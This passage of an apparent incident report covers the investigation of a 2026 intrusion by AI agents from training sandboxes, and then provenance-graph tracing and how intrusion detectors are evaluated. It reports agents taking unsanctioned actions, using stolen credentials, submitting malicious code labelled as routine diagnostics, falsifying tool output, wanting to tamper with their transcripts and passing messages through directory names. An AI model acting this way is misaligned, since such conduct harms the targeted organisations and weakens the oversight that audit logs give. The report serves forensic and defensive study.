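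METR estimated without relying on tracing that container resets had erased 3–4% of activity. It measured how long some resets had lasted, assumed the others were similar, and arrived at 7.5% of agents' running time. It then lowered the figure for reasons that OpenAI redacted. The lower figure agrees with the tracing results, but outsiders cannot check the adjustment.

Hugging Face had no comparable way to estimate its gaps, since nobody knows how many actions the agents took. Swarm traces provided a partial test by accident. It came across the chains of shortened links while looking into how OpenAI's agents had used a startup's product, then collected the links from the period of the attack and decoded more than 80,000 payloads. Hugging Face said the payloads duplicated ones it already had, which suggests that its investigation had found most of what the agents sent through that route. But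 the company had not known about this list of links, which had been publicly accessible for more than two months and contained some of its credentials, which it had revoked in July.

HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* analyses more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories. An investigation of only a company's own logs can therefore miss copies of the evidence that anyone, including another attacker, can download.

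AISI reviewed every run, so it could report how often the behaviour occurred. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and one of the 35 Sol runs contained unsanctioned actions. These rates are lower bounds because the scans and the experts may have missed some actions. AISI is also auditing older evaluations for similar behaviour, but it can do so only where it kept the transcripts.

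### Rebuilding the times of actions

The actions in METR's transcripts had no timestamps, so METR dated them by finding moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date or receiving a web response that included a time. A program extracted these times and discarded any that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with its start and end times. For the early parts of some runs, METR also used the time when the agent's first message appeared on the board.

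Between two clock readings, METR assumed that every entry in the transcript took equally long. If an agent saw time *t*₁ at entry *n*₁ and time *t*₂ at entry *n*₂, the estimated time of an entry *n* between them is

*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*n* − *n*₁) / (*n*₂ − *n*₁).

Suppose the clock reads 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:30 at entry 260. Entry 220 is a third of the way along, so the estimate is 10:10. But if entry 205 was a program that ran for 20 minutes, the true time would be about 10:23. The method works well when clock readings are close together but can fail badly when they are far apart.

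METR tested the method by hiding one known clock reading at a time and estimating it from the readings around it. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. METR acknowledges that this test overstates the method's accuracy, because clock readings tend to cluster and most of the hidden ones had close neighbours.

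For a better test, METR chose 20 actions and asked OpenAI for their exact times, which it did not have itself. Ten were clock readings that METR had extracted, and these were correct to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between readings, and METR's estimates for them were correct to within a few minutes. Only those ten tested the interpolation, and ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. The exact times did rule out an error that would have shifted every run, such as a wrong time zone.

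Larger errors could still put events in the wrong order. METR's analysis at one point placed a case of falsified output before the message board existed. METR now thinks that either the date was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the event was not falsification.

Agents often knew the time only because they had internet access they were not supposed to have. A well-contained system would produce fewer time readings, so the same method would probably give worse results. Saving a timestamp with each tool call would avoid the problem. OpenAI could retrieve exact times for 20 actions, which suggests that some system had recorded them.

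### Using models to read the logs

Hugging Face's timeline lists "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" among the ways AI agents change an attack (quoted in Willison, 2026). METR's case involved 1,300 transcripts. If they averaged two million tokens, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 145,000 hours, or roughly 70 working years, to read them all. At the highest rate OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, models could process the same text in under seven minutes.

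METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for nearly all of its analysis, including twelve full passes over the transcripts to look for particular kinds of behaviour. It estimates that six days of work used about $400,000 in API credits. That is around $300 per transcript, counting repeated passes and abandoned experiments. OpenAI provided the credits free, and few outside investigators could pay for them themselves.

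Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports a similar gain in speed, with analysis agents doing in hours what would usually take days. The agents rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face published the fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27, eleven days after the disclosure.

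Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Both noze and tl;dr sec identify the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running it in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

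Safety filters also interfered with METR's use of Sol. OpenAI removed them for METR, which called this crucial to its work. An investigator without the developer's cooperation would have had to do what Hugging Face did.

Problems with accuracy were harder to fix than problems with access. An analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another agent described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed the falsified tool output, which METR found only after follow-up work and a new search for tampering. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten results, but only three to six were genuine.

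The early coverage test roughly measures how much a model can miss. METR's analysis agent identified who wrote three of 15 messages. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and identified who wrote six, so the first search had missed at least half of those that could be found. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise rate, and METR's later searches were more persistent. Still, the task was to locate a known message in a known set of files, which is easier than recognising an unfamiliar kind of misconduct.

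Errors of judgement were harder to catch. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it routine diagnostics. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first may have overstated how serious the behaviour was, since other agents on the board had approved it. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so METR worries that its own report may be too charitable.

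Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the attacking agents, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. METR noticed no lies but is not confident that it would have noticed them. Hugging Face avoided this risk by using a model with no known role in the attack. If OpenAI had allowed an unrelated model on its premises, METR could have reduced the risk by giving that model a sample of transcripts and comparing the results.

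METR replies that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, and the reading-time estimate supports this. METR also believes that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, so using AI made the investigation faster but less reliable.

Using a model that may be unreliable weakens some findings more than others. Investigators can check whether a decoded file opens, and a program can verify a signature or compare a timestamp with a known one, so these results hold up even if an unreliable model helped to produce them. METR's count of at least 96 transcripts with falsified output is also fairly safe as a minimum. Its finding that agents rarely thought about hiding from humans is much weaker, because a search that misses half the cases would make the behaviour look rarer than it is. Results also depend on the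 search criteria. One search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier and looser criteria gave about 50%.

People still had to read the models' output. METR's analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow, and the important findings were hard to pick out. METR ran searches for large joint projects and for team structures among the agents but did not have time to read much of what the searches returned.

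## How provenance graphs are recorded and traced

METR linked messages to runs by having a model read the transcripts. Investigators of ordinary intrusions have a more mechanical method. They turn operating-system events into a provenance graph and follow its edges backward from an alert to find what led to it, or forward to find what it affected. King, Mao and colleagues report in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* that their program could produce such a graph from a log of about 56 million events in 26 seconds. The method's main weakness is that it finds everything that could have influenced an event, which is usually far more than what did.

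### From system calls to timed edges

A program must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. Each request is a system call, so the kernel is a natural place to record what programs do. In a provenance graph, each recorded call becomes an edge between two nodes, pointing the way the data flowed. Edges run from a file to the process that reads it, from a process to a file it writes, from a parent process to a child it starts, and from a process to a network connection it sends data over.

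Each edge also has a start time and an end time. *ProGQL* (2025), a query system for provenance graphs, uses these times to define when one event can depend on another. Suppose event *e*₁ runs from node *u*₁ to node *v*₁, and event *e*₂ runs from *u*₂ to *v*₂. Then *e*₂ can depend on *e*₁ if

*v*₁ = *u*₂ and start(*e*₁) < end(*e*₂).

In other words, *e*₁ must lead to the node where *e*₂ begins, and it must start before *e*₂ is over.

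If a program reads the password file and then edits it, a graph with one node for each has an edge in each direction, as if the program and the file had each caused the other. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) explains that a single node cannot represent a changing object without risking such cycles. One solution is to add a new node whenever an object changes. Linux Provenance Modules (LPM), which Bates, Tian and colleagues present in *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, does this, so its graph shows that the program read version 0 of the file and produced version 1.

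### Tracing backward and forward

Backward tracing goes back to BackTracker, a tool that King and Chen introduced in 2003. It starts from a suspicious object, such as a changed file or an unexpected connection, and works through the log in reverse:

1. Put the suspicious object in the graph and give it a time limit, the earliest moment at which the investigator knows something was wrong with it.
2. Take the latest event not yet examined.
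3. If the event's destination is in the graph and the event happened no later than that object's limit, add the edge.
4. If the event's source is new to the graph, add it as well, with the time of the event as its limit.
5. Return to step 2 until no events remain.

The limits matter because a process can pass on only what it has already received, so anything it reads after writing a file cannot have affected what it wrote.

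The table below applies the method to ten events, with times in seconds. Processes A, B, C and D run the commands of four agents. All four can open *tool.py*, a file in a shared package cache. At time 7, B connects to an outside address and sets off an alert.

| Time | Event | Edge | Part of the backward trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads *brief.txt* | *brief.txt* → A | Yes |
| 2 | C reads *data.csv* | *data.csv* → C | No, because C had no effect on B before the alert |
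| 3 | A writes *tool.py* | A → *tool.py* | Yes |
| 4 | A reads *keys.txt* | *keys.txt* → A | No, because A had already written *tool.py* |
| 5 | B reads *tool.py* | *tool.py* → B | Yes |
| 6 | C changes *tool.py* | C → *tool.py* | No, because B had already read the file |
| 7 | B opens the connection | B → connection | Yes |
| 8 | B reads *manual.txt* | *manual.txt* → B | No, because the connection was already open |
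| 9 | D reads *tool.py* | *tool.py* → D | No, because D did not affect B |
| 10 | B writes *report.txt* | B → *report.txt* | No, because the file did not affect the connection |

The trace starts at the connection, with a limit of 7, and adds B with the same limit. It skips C's change at time 6 because *tool.py* is not yet in the graph. It then adds *tool.py* with a limit of 5, A with a limit of 3, and finally *brief.txt*. This gives a single chain of four edges from *brief.txt* through A, *tool.py* and B to the connection.

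Without the times, an investigator would follow eight of the ten edges and conclude that the contents of *keys.txt* might have left through the connection, by way of *tool.py*. The times rule out that route, because A read *keys.txt* only after writing *tool.py*. They also show that C changed *tool.py* too late to affect B.

The *ProGQL* test compares only neighbouring pairs of events, so it can find false dependencies when an event lasts a long time. Suppose process P shares memory with process Q from time 1 to time 10. Q writes a file at time 2, and P reads a secret at time 9. Each neighbouring pair passes the test, yet the secret cannot have reached the file. BackTracker avoids this mistake by carrying the earliest time limit back along the chain. Since Q wrote the file at time 2, BackTracker ignores anything P read after that, even though the two processes were still sharing memory.

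King and colleagues extended the tool to trace forward as well. A forward trace reads the log from the earliest event and adds an edge if its source was already affected when the event happened. Starting from A's write at time 3, it reaches B at 5, the connection at 7, D at 9 and *report.txt* at 10. The link to D is uncertain, because C had changed *tool.py* in the meantime. D read A's text if C only added a line, but not if C replaced the whole file. A conservative trace includes the link in either case. According to the survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), investigators often trace both backward to find the entry point and forward to assess the damage.

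Tracers also leave out some real dependencies that would clutter the graph. For example, the Linux login program reads and writes a shared list of sessions, so every login appears to depend on all earlier ones. King and colleagues filter out that file. They also ignore the link that forms when one process creates a file and another lists the directory. An ordinary intruder would find it hard to do much through that link alone, but OpenAI's agents used directory names as messages in July, so a tracer for agents would have to keep such events.

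*Minos* (2026) is a system in which several AI agents carry out backward tracing together. It defines the goal more narrowly, as finding the causal ancestors of the alert that are also relevant to the attack. A program can find the ancestors by rule, but deciding which are relevant takes judgment.

### What each capture point records

Several parts of a machine can record events. Wang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection*, counted the monitoring tools used in earlier research. Linux's built-in audit system was the most common, with 13 of 47 uses, followed by CamFlow, a research system that relies on kernel security hooks, with 11.

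The Linux audit system records system calls and their arguments, such as the path of a file a program asked to open. The kernel compares each call with a set of filters and sends matching records to a background program, which writes them to disk. The calling program has to wait during much of this, and *ProTracer*, by Ma, Zhang and Xu, reports slowdowns of up to 43%. A slow logging pipeline can also miss events. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* finds that several recently proposed audit systems fail to generate entries for the vast majority of attack events, so a graph may lack suspicious edges only because the logger fell behind.

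Kernel security hooks are points where the kernel checks permission before a program touches a file, socket or other object. LPM adds more than 170 recording hooks, each directly after one of these checks, so it records only actions the kernel allowed. If the kernel refuses an agent's attempt to open a protected file, an investigator has to look elsewhere for evidence of the attempt. LPM also blocks any action it cannot record. This helps keep the record complete, but a fault in the recorder could halt a training job.

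LPM requires changes to the kernel, while CamFlow uses a self-contained kernel module and Linux's existing hooks for security checks and network packets. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017) reports that CamFlow's developers had abandoned earlier systems because they could not keep the code up to date with new kernels, and that CamFlow has been much easier to maintain.

The audit system and CamFlow also cover different events. Wang, Bu and colleagues found that the audit system records directory operations better, while CamFlow also records memory mapping and the loading of kernel modules. Neither records changes to environment variables, the settings a program passes to programs it starts. In a training sandbox, these can include a credential or the address of the package store, so missing these changes could matter.

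eBPF programs are small programs that an administrator loads into a running kernel and attaches to chosen points. They can record system calls, security checks or network traffic, and can filter events before copying them out. This makes them easier to deploy than a modified kernel, but their view depends on where they are attached. At the start of a system call, an eBPF program sees what a process asked for. At a security hook, it sees the object that the kernel found. Wang, Bu and colleagues list one audit tool built on eBPF, eAudit, with a single use in the research they counted.

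BackTracker's original logger recorded a guest system's events from outside the guest, through the virtual-machine monitor (the software that runs the virtual machine). The monitor alerted the logger whenever a guest program made a system call, and the logger read the guest's memory to identify the processes and files involved. An agent with root access inside the guest could not reach the logger or its files. But the logger relied on the guest kernel's data structures to interpret the memory, so an intruder who took over that kernel could act without appearing in the graph. A lab that runs agents in microVMs could use a similar design to recover the process activity that ordinary host sensors miss, though it would need to keep the logger matched to each guest kernel.

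| Capture point | What it records | What an investigator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Linux audit | System calls and their arguments | The kernel and the background program that stores the records |
| Security hooks (LPM, CamFlow) | Access to files, sockets and other kernel objects | The kernel, the recorder and its storage |
| eBPF programs | Events at the points where they are attached | The kernel, the collecting program and anyone able to load or remove eBPF programs |
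| Virtual-machine monitor | The guest's system calls, disk use and network traffic | The monitor and its host, and the guest kernel for the meaning of what it records |

### Joining records from different machines

When a trace reaches a network connection, it has to continue on the machine at the other end. The sender's log has an edge from a process to the connection, and the receiver's log has one from the connection to a process. A program can join the two edges if the addresses, port numbers and times agree. King and colleagues also match each TCP packet's sequence number, which marks its place in the data stream, so they can follow individual packets.

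In one test by King and colleagues, their tool traced an alert on a web server back to the public server where a worm had entered the network, then traced forward to two more infected machines. To limit the number of packets to follow, the tool found the earliest process in the trace that had received network data and followed only the most recent packet that process had received. This worked for the worm, but they note that an intruder who knew the rule could hide behind an innocent request that arrived at the right moment.

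Flow records from network equipment can help where a host has no sensor, but they identify only a machine's address, not the process using it. If a gateway rewrites addresses, the investigator also needs its translation records. LPM makes forgery on the network harder by signing outgoing packets. The receiving host drops any packet with an invalid signature, but this works only if the hosts share a system for distributing keys.

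Clusters reuse sandbox addresses, so a workload identity is better than an address for joining records. A workload identity is a credential that the control plane issues to one sandbox or service, and the receiving service can log it with each request. Identifying the person responsible is harder. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for recording what agents do, states that no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authorisation back to the person who gave it.

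The machines' clocks also have to agree. Suppose B in the example runs on a separate machine whose clock is three seconds slow. Its log records the reading of *tool.py* at time 2, before A wrote the file at time 3, so the trace leaves out A. If the clock is instead two seconds fast, the log records the reading at time 7, and C's change at time 6 wrongly appears to be a cause. If every clock is within δ seconds of the true time, investigators can be sure of the order of two events on different machines only if their recorded times differ by more than 2δ. Messages between machines can reveal clock errors, because a message can't arrive before it is sent. If the logs record it arriving earlier, the clocks disagree by at least the apparent gap.

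A shared proxy breaks the join because it ends the sandbox's connection and opens its own to the outside address, so the destination receives traffic only from the proxy. If 200 runs sent requests through the proxy in the preceding minute, any of them could be the source. The join can be restored if the proxy records which incoming request led to each outgoing one. A shared credential causes a similar problem in an identity log, as it did in OpenAI's package store. When runs share both a proxy and a credential, and the proxy keeps no record of its own, investigators have little evidence besides timing.

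A trace also stops at any machine without a sensor, which is why Hugging Face needed the logs it retrieved from the Modal sandbox.

### Dependency explosion

The kernel can see what goes into a process and what comes out, but it cannot see which input led to which output. A tracer that wants to miss nothing therefore has to link each output to every earlier input. If a server handles *n* requests in turn, each with one input and one output, the graph will contain

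1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

links, when only *n* of them are real. For 1,000 requests that makes 500,500 links, of which 499,500 are false.

The worked example avoided this problem because the cache was a directory, where each file has its own node. Many package stores are instead servers, and the agents would upload and download files through a long-running process. B's download would then appear to depend on every earlier upload to the server, by any agent.

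Lee, Zhang and Xu give a realistic example in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. Over 29 minutes, a user visited 11 websites in Firefox and received 14 emails. One email contained a link to a malicious program, which the user downloaded and ran. When the researchers traced the program back through the Linux audit log, they got a graph with 354 edges. The graph showed that the program had come from Firefox, but Firefox had 225 connections, and any of them could have been the source.

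Timing did not help much in this case. Firefox hands file writes to a separate thread, which may carry them out later. Between opening the malicious page and writing the file, Firefox used 21 harmless connections, and the connection closest in time to the write was to Google.

Larger systems produce far larger graphs. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) notes that a graph can have more than a million edges, and cites a survey in which managers responsible for endpoint security products wanted about 10 to 100. *HADES* (2024), which detects attacks on Microsoft's account management system, Active Directory, describes similar growth when a graph links machines by network connections alone. It limits this growth by grouping events by logon session. Agents' events could be grouped by run identifier in the same way.

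Another approach, taint analysis, labels data and follows the labels through individual program instructions. This gives far fewer false links, but Ma, Zhang and Xu report that it can make programs several times slower without special hardware. It can also miss indirect influence, such as when a program reads a secret and writes "yes" or "no" depending on what it finds, without copying any of the secret.

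### Splitting a process into units of work

A remedy with less overhead is to divide a long-running process into units, each of which handles one request or task. The tracer then links an output only to inputs in the same unit, or in other units that passed work to it. The results depend on finding the right boundaries. Lee, Zhang and Xu tested an older method that starts a new unit at each network read. It cut their Firefox graph from 354 edges to 145, but also removed the path back to the malicious email, which an investigator would have needed.

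Their own system, BEEP, uses the loops in which programs wait for events and process them, and treats each pass through a loop as a unit. They found such loops in all 94 long-running programs they examined. BEEP first observes training runs of the program to find the loops and the places where one unit leaves work for another, such as a queue. It then modifies the program to make special system calls at those points. In the Firefox case, this reduced the graph to 23 edges and identified the correct email and website.

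BEEP does not need source code, but its users must be able to modify the program and run it on a good range of inputs during training. If the training misses a feature, the trace can break. In *MPI*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues forgot to use Firefox's back button when training BEEP, and had to add it before BEEP could recover the full chain.

ProTracer uses BEEP's units but stores less. It keeps a running list of the sources that have influenced each unit, and writes a log entry only when the unit changes a file or sends data. If a unit receives data from two connections and then saves a file, the entry for the file names both. ProTracer needs the same modifications and training as BEEP, plus its own kernel module. The smaller log limits some investigations, because it will not show that a process opened a file unless a file change or data transmission followed.

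MPI sets boundaries according to how a program organises its work. A developer marks a few data structures in the source code, such as the one that represents a browser tab, and the compiler inserts recording code wherever the program switches between them. Firefox, which has about eight million lines of code, needed 36 marks, from which the compiler found 6,867 places to instrument. Trial runs of the tested programs reached fewer than 20% of such places, which suggests that a method based on training could miss many of them. *autoMPI*, by Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, automates the search for structures to mark.

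Developers can also choose unit boundaries to suit the investigation. In a simulated leak from a file server, BEEP's graph had 962 nodes because it treated each command as a unit. MPI's graph had 224 nodes when it divided the work by connection and 78 when it divided the work by user. For a shared package store, dividing by run would be useful. MPI's main requirement is source code, so a lab could use it on software it builds itself but often not on a commercial product.

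*OmegaLog*, by Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues, uses the messages that programs already write to their own logs to divide a process into units. It analyses a program in advance to find its log messages and the orders in which they can appear. While the program runs, a kernel module labels each message with its process, thread and time. The investigator can then split the process into units and attach the messages to the graph. This adds details that system calls lack, such as the database query that a web request triggered.

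OmegaLog does not modify the program, but it relies on the program to write suitable log messages. Of the 79 programs its developers surveyed, 64 wrote such messages while processing events. Most of the other 15 had graphical interfaces. Some programs write these messages only at a detailed logging level, which an administrator has to turn on before an incident. The analysis works only on C and C++ programs, so it excludes agent programs written in Python. It can also miss messages. It recovered 64% of the logging statements it identified in the database PostgreSQL and 31% in the download tool wget.

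Labs have an easier task with their own agent programs, because each pass through an agent's loop is a natural unit. The developers can record the run identifier and the start and end of each tool call, and a tracer can use these marks to separate the processes and files that belong to different calls. Shared services can do the same for each request if the sandbox passes the identifier along. But the marks do not separate what the model has read, because earlier tool outputs remain in its context. As Sardianos and colleagues point out, any part of that context could have influenced the next action.

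## Tests of provenance analysis against staged intrusions

To check a trace, researchers need to know what the intruder did, which victims of real attacks rarely know. Most tests of provenance analysis therefore use intrusions that DARPA, the US defence research agency, staged in 2018 and 2019. Researchers have mainly used them to test detectors, which are programs that search a provenance graph for signs of an attack. Many papers report nearly perfect scores, but newer studies with stricter rules find that detectors raise many false alarms, miss most of an attack, or both.

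### The DARPA exercises

DARPA's Transparent Computing programme had research teams build provenance recorders and then had attackers break into machines running them. *Xanthus* (2020) describes the April 2018 exercise, known as E3, as a two-week engagement with five recorders running on FreeBSD, Android, Windows and Linux. According to FKIE-CAD's *DARPA TC3*, simulated background activity ran continuously, while the attackers worked only from nine to five on weekdays. They typically broke in through a web server or browser, installed a remote-control program and tried to gain administrator rights. A similar exercise, E5, followed in May 2019.

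PIDSMaker's *Datasets* lists 21 attacks in the two exercises and describes nine, which lasted between 8 and 54 minutes. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) count 41 million events in the E3 logs from the recorder CADETS and 813 million in those from TRACE, in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*.

In September 2019 DARPA tested whether the technology could scale to a thousand machines. DARPA's *Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC)* describes 500 to 1,000 virtual Windows machines, on which scripts edited documents, exchanged emails and browsed websites. Attackers moved from machine to machine over three days. *End-To-End Anomaly Detection for Identifying Malicious Cyber Behavior through NLP-Based Log Embeddings* (2021) reports that the data contain over 17 billion events from about 500 machines in one week.

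DARPA warned that the OpTC data were "practically guaranteed to be imperfect", and the E3 data have serious faults too. Guerra and colleagues found gaps of up to 8.5 days in the FiveDirections logs, which give a command line for only 3.1% of processes. The background activity is also poorly documented. *Xanthus* reports that its researchers asked DARPA for the scripts that generated this activity but could not obtain them, so outsiders do not know exactly what counted as normal. *Building Next-Generation Datasets for Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the available datasets have outdated attacks, short time spans and fragmented attack chains.

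The worst problem is the labels, which mark nodes or events as part of an attack. DARPA supplied written accounts of the attacks, and researchers had to work out which log entries those accounts referred to. For OpTC, one method labels all traffic from a compromised machine as malicious. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) reports that this method labels about 25,000 network flows as malicious, though many are legitimate. A corrected set of labels still misses some events that clearly belong to the documented attacks.

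There are also very few attacks. CADETS recorded three in E3, and all began with the same web server. Even if the three were independent, a detector that found them all could have a true detection rate as low as 29%, because a detector with that rate would still find all three about 2.5% of the time.

### From attack stages to normal behaviour

Early detectors such as HOLMES and POIROT relied on experts to describe attack behaviour in advance. *RADAR* (Milajerdi, Hossain and colleagues, 2022) shows the design of HOLMES, which uses rules to recognise suspicious steps and arranges them into stages, such as initial compromise, internal reconnaissance and privilege escalation. HOLMES raises an alarm when the connected stages together pass a threshold. POIROT looks for a part of the provenance graph that matches a known attack pattern.

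UNICORN and KAIROS instead learn normal behaviour and flag departures from it. UNICORN keeps compact running summaries of the graph. KAIROS uses a graph neural network, which describes each node partly from its neighbours, and gives every event an anomaly score.

*Orthrus* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach further. It learns to predict the type of event that connects two nodes, such as a read or a write, and treats large prediction errors as suspicious. It keeps the nodes that score higher than any in an attack-free validation period, splits them into two clusters and drops the less unusual cluster. It then traces outward from the remaining nodes to reconstruct the attack.

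### What counts as a correct alarm

Jiang and colleagues compared DARPA's accounts of the attacks with the logs by hand and found 68 malicious nodes among the 268,153 in the CADETS test data. Earlier studies had labelled many more nodes as malicious. Some included every node within two steps of an attack node, which gives 12,852. The KAIROS evaluation included every node in the same batch of events as an attack node (4,929), and the evaluation of another detector included all descendants of the attack's source (2,062). Broad labels inflate a detector's measured precision, because the harmless neighbours it flags count as correct detections.

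*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) shows how much a scoring method can inflate a detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. On the CADETS data, a detector called ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms, and only seven (one in 142) were on nodes that its own labels marked as malicious. Its scoring method still gave a precision of 93.8%. The method credited the detector with every labelled node near an alarm, which produced 12,847 correct detections from 994 alarms. It also ignored false alarms close to a labelled node.

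Jiang and colleagues count an attack as detected if the system flags at least one node directly involved in it. By this measure, Orthrus found every attack in six DARPA datasets, and Bilot and Pasquier (2025) report in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* that it raised fewer false alarms than its rivals. Flagging one node is a reasonable test of an alarm, since one good lead can start an investigation, but a detector can pass it while missing nearly everything else the attacker did.

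### Stricter re-evaluations

Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight leading detectors in one framework and concluded that none was ready for practical use. Retraining the same detector gave widely varying results, some detectors had learned from the test data, and developers had often tuned their own system but not the ones they compared it with. Bilot and colleagues also built Velox, a small neural network that uses only the text attached to two connected nodes, such as file paths and command lines. It matched or beat the more complex detectors on five of seven DARPA datasets.

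The detectors were compared by attack detection precision (ADP), which measures what share of the attacks a detector finds at each level of precision. ADP is 1 if the detector finds every attack without a false alarm. Orthrus and Velox both scored close to 1 on the CADETS data.

Later studies could not match that result with the same detectors. Moon and colleagues found that the released code for Orthrus and Velox saves several checkpoints during training and picks the one that does best on the test attacks. A company could not choose this way, because it has no labels showing which activity is an attack. When Moon and colleagues used the final checkpoint instead, the average ADP on CADETS fell from 0.53 to 0.28 for Orthrus and from 0.33 to 0.18 for Velox. They also ranked all nodes by suspicion and counted how far down the list an analyst would have to read.

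| Data | Detector | Attack nodes among the top 100 | Nodes to read before every attack appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | Orthrus | 7 | 1,228 |
| CADETS | Velox | 5 | 1,174 |
| ClearScope | Orthrus | 1 | 15 |
| ClearScope | Velox | 1 | 47 |
| THEIA | Orthrus | 3 | 15,377 |
| THEIA | Velox | 10 | 443 |

These figures are averages over repeated training. Even the better ones are optimistic, because an analyst would not know when the last attack had appeared. Small choices also matter a great deal, and Velox reached an ADP of 1 on CADETS with a different encoding of file paths.

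Guerra and colleagues tested whether detectors identify the processes involved in an attack. They chose checkpoints and alarm thresholds without using the test period, and scored only processes. Velox's ADP on CADETS was 0.87 under their labels, much better than in Moon and colleagues' test. On average, 88% of its alarms were correct, but they covered only about 0.4% of the attack's processes, so they would give an investigator a reliable starting point but show almost none of the attack.

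They also tried a simple rule that flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in the training data. This rule had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on all four E3 datasets. On THEIA, it found about 60% of the attack processes (recall), and 18% of its alarms were correct (precision).

THEIA was also the only dataset on which a complex model clearly did better than the other learned detectors. Its logs contain values for 87% of the descriptive fields, such as command lines and paths, compared with 24% for CADETS. Guerra and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that a lab would gain more from recording full paths and command lines than from using a more elaborate detector.

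### How false alarms add up

Attacks are so rare in these logs that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. If a log has *M* malicious events and *B* benign ones, and a detector flags a share *r* of the malicious events and a share *f* of the benign ones, then

precision = *rM* / (*rM* + *fB*).

Suppose a log has a billion events, of which 10,000 belong to an attack. A detector that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags one benign event in a thousand will raise 9,000 correct alarms and about a million false ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. An analyst who spent one minute on each alarm would need about eight working years to check them all. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only one benign event in 111,000.

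A training cluster can quickly produce a billion events. At about 3 million sandboxes a day, one unit of DeepSeek's platform would produce that many in a day if each sandbox generated just 333.

In a stable environment, a careful threshold can keep the number of false alarms low. Orthrus and Velox set theirs at the highest score seen in the validation period. Moon and colleagues point out that if later benign activity resembles that period, the expected number of false alarms is

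*N*(test) / (*N*(validation) + 1),

where *N* is the number of benign nodes. A detector that uses one day for validation and then runs for 30 similar days would therefore raise about 30 false alarms, whether the machine has a thousand nodes a day or a million. But the threshold needs enough validation data. In one test on CADETS, cutting the validation data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464. The formula also fails if later activity looks different, which is common on real machines.

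### Evidence from industry

Bilot and Pasquier cite an industry study by Dong and colleagues (2023) to support the view that a practical detector should find every attack with as few false alarms as possible, but need not flag every node involved. They also argue that tens of thousands of flagged nodes would overwhelm an analyst. Managers of endpoint security products have asked for far smaller graphs.

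In *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026), Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, including researchers from the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested five published detectors on data from real customers' machines. The data came from services that protect about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux users. In one real attack, intruders took over more than 2,000 cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers trained each detector on four days of one server's logs and tested it on the first day of the attack.

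| Detector | Share of the attack found | Share of alarms that were correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 39% | 10% | 116,374 |
| Flash | 0.35% | 1% | 9,668 |
| Orthrus | 0.03% | 50% | 9 |
| Kairos | 1.6% | 11% | 28,302 |
| NodLink | 86% | 41% | 39,830 |

The comparison is rough because the detectors do not all count the same units, but it still shows how hard it is to find most of an attack while keeping false alarms low. Orthrus, the most cautious detector, averaged nine correct alarms and nine false ones, and in one run it missed the attack entirely. NodLink found most of the attack because the intruders' command lines looked unusual, but it would have given an analyst almost 40,000 false alarms from one server in one day.

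Grouping the alarms would give analysts fewer to check. A program becomes a new node each time it runs, so in one test NodLink's 27,329 correct alarms came from 112 distinct entities and its 39,817 false alarms from 321. An analyst who checked one alarm per entity would read 433 instead of about 67,000. Xiao and colleagues also tried grouping processes that behaved alike and treating the most frequent ones as harmless. This cut NodLink's false-alarm rate on a changeable machine from about 25% to 10%, and there were about a third as many groups as false alarms.

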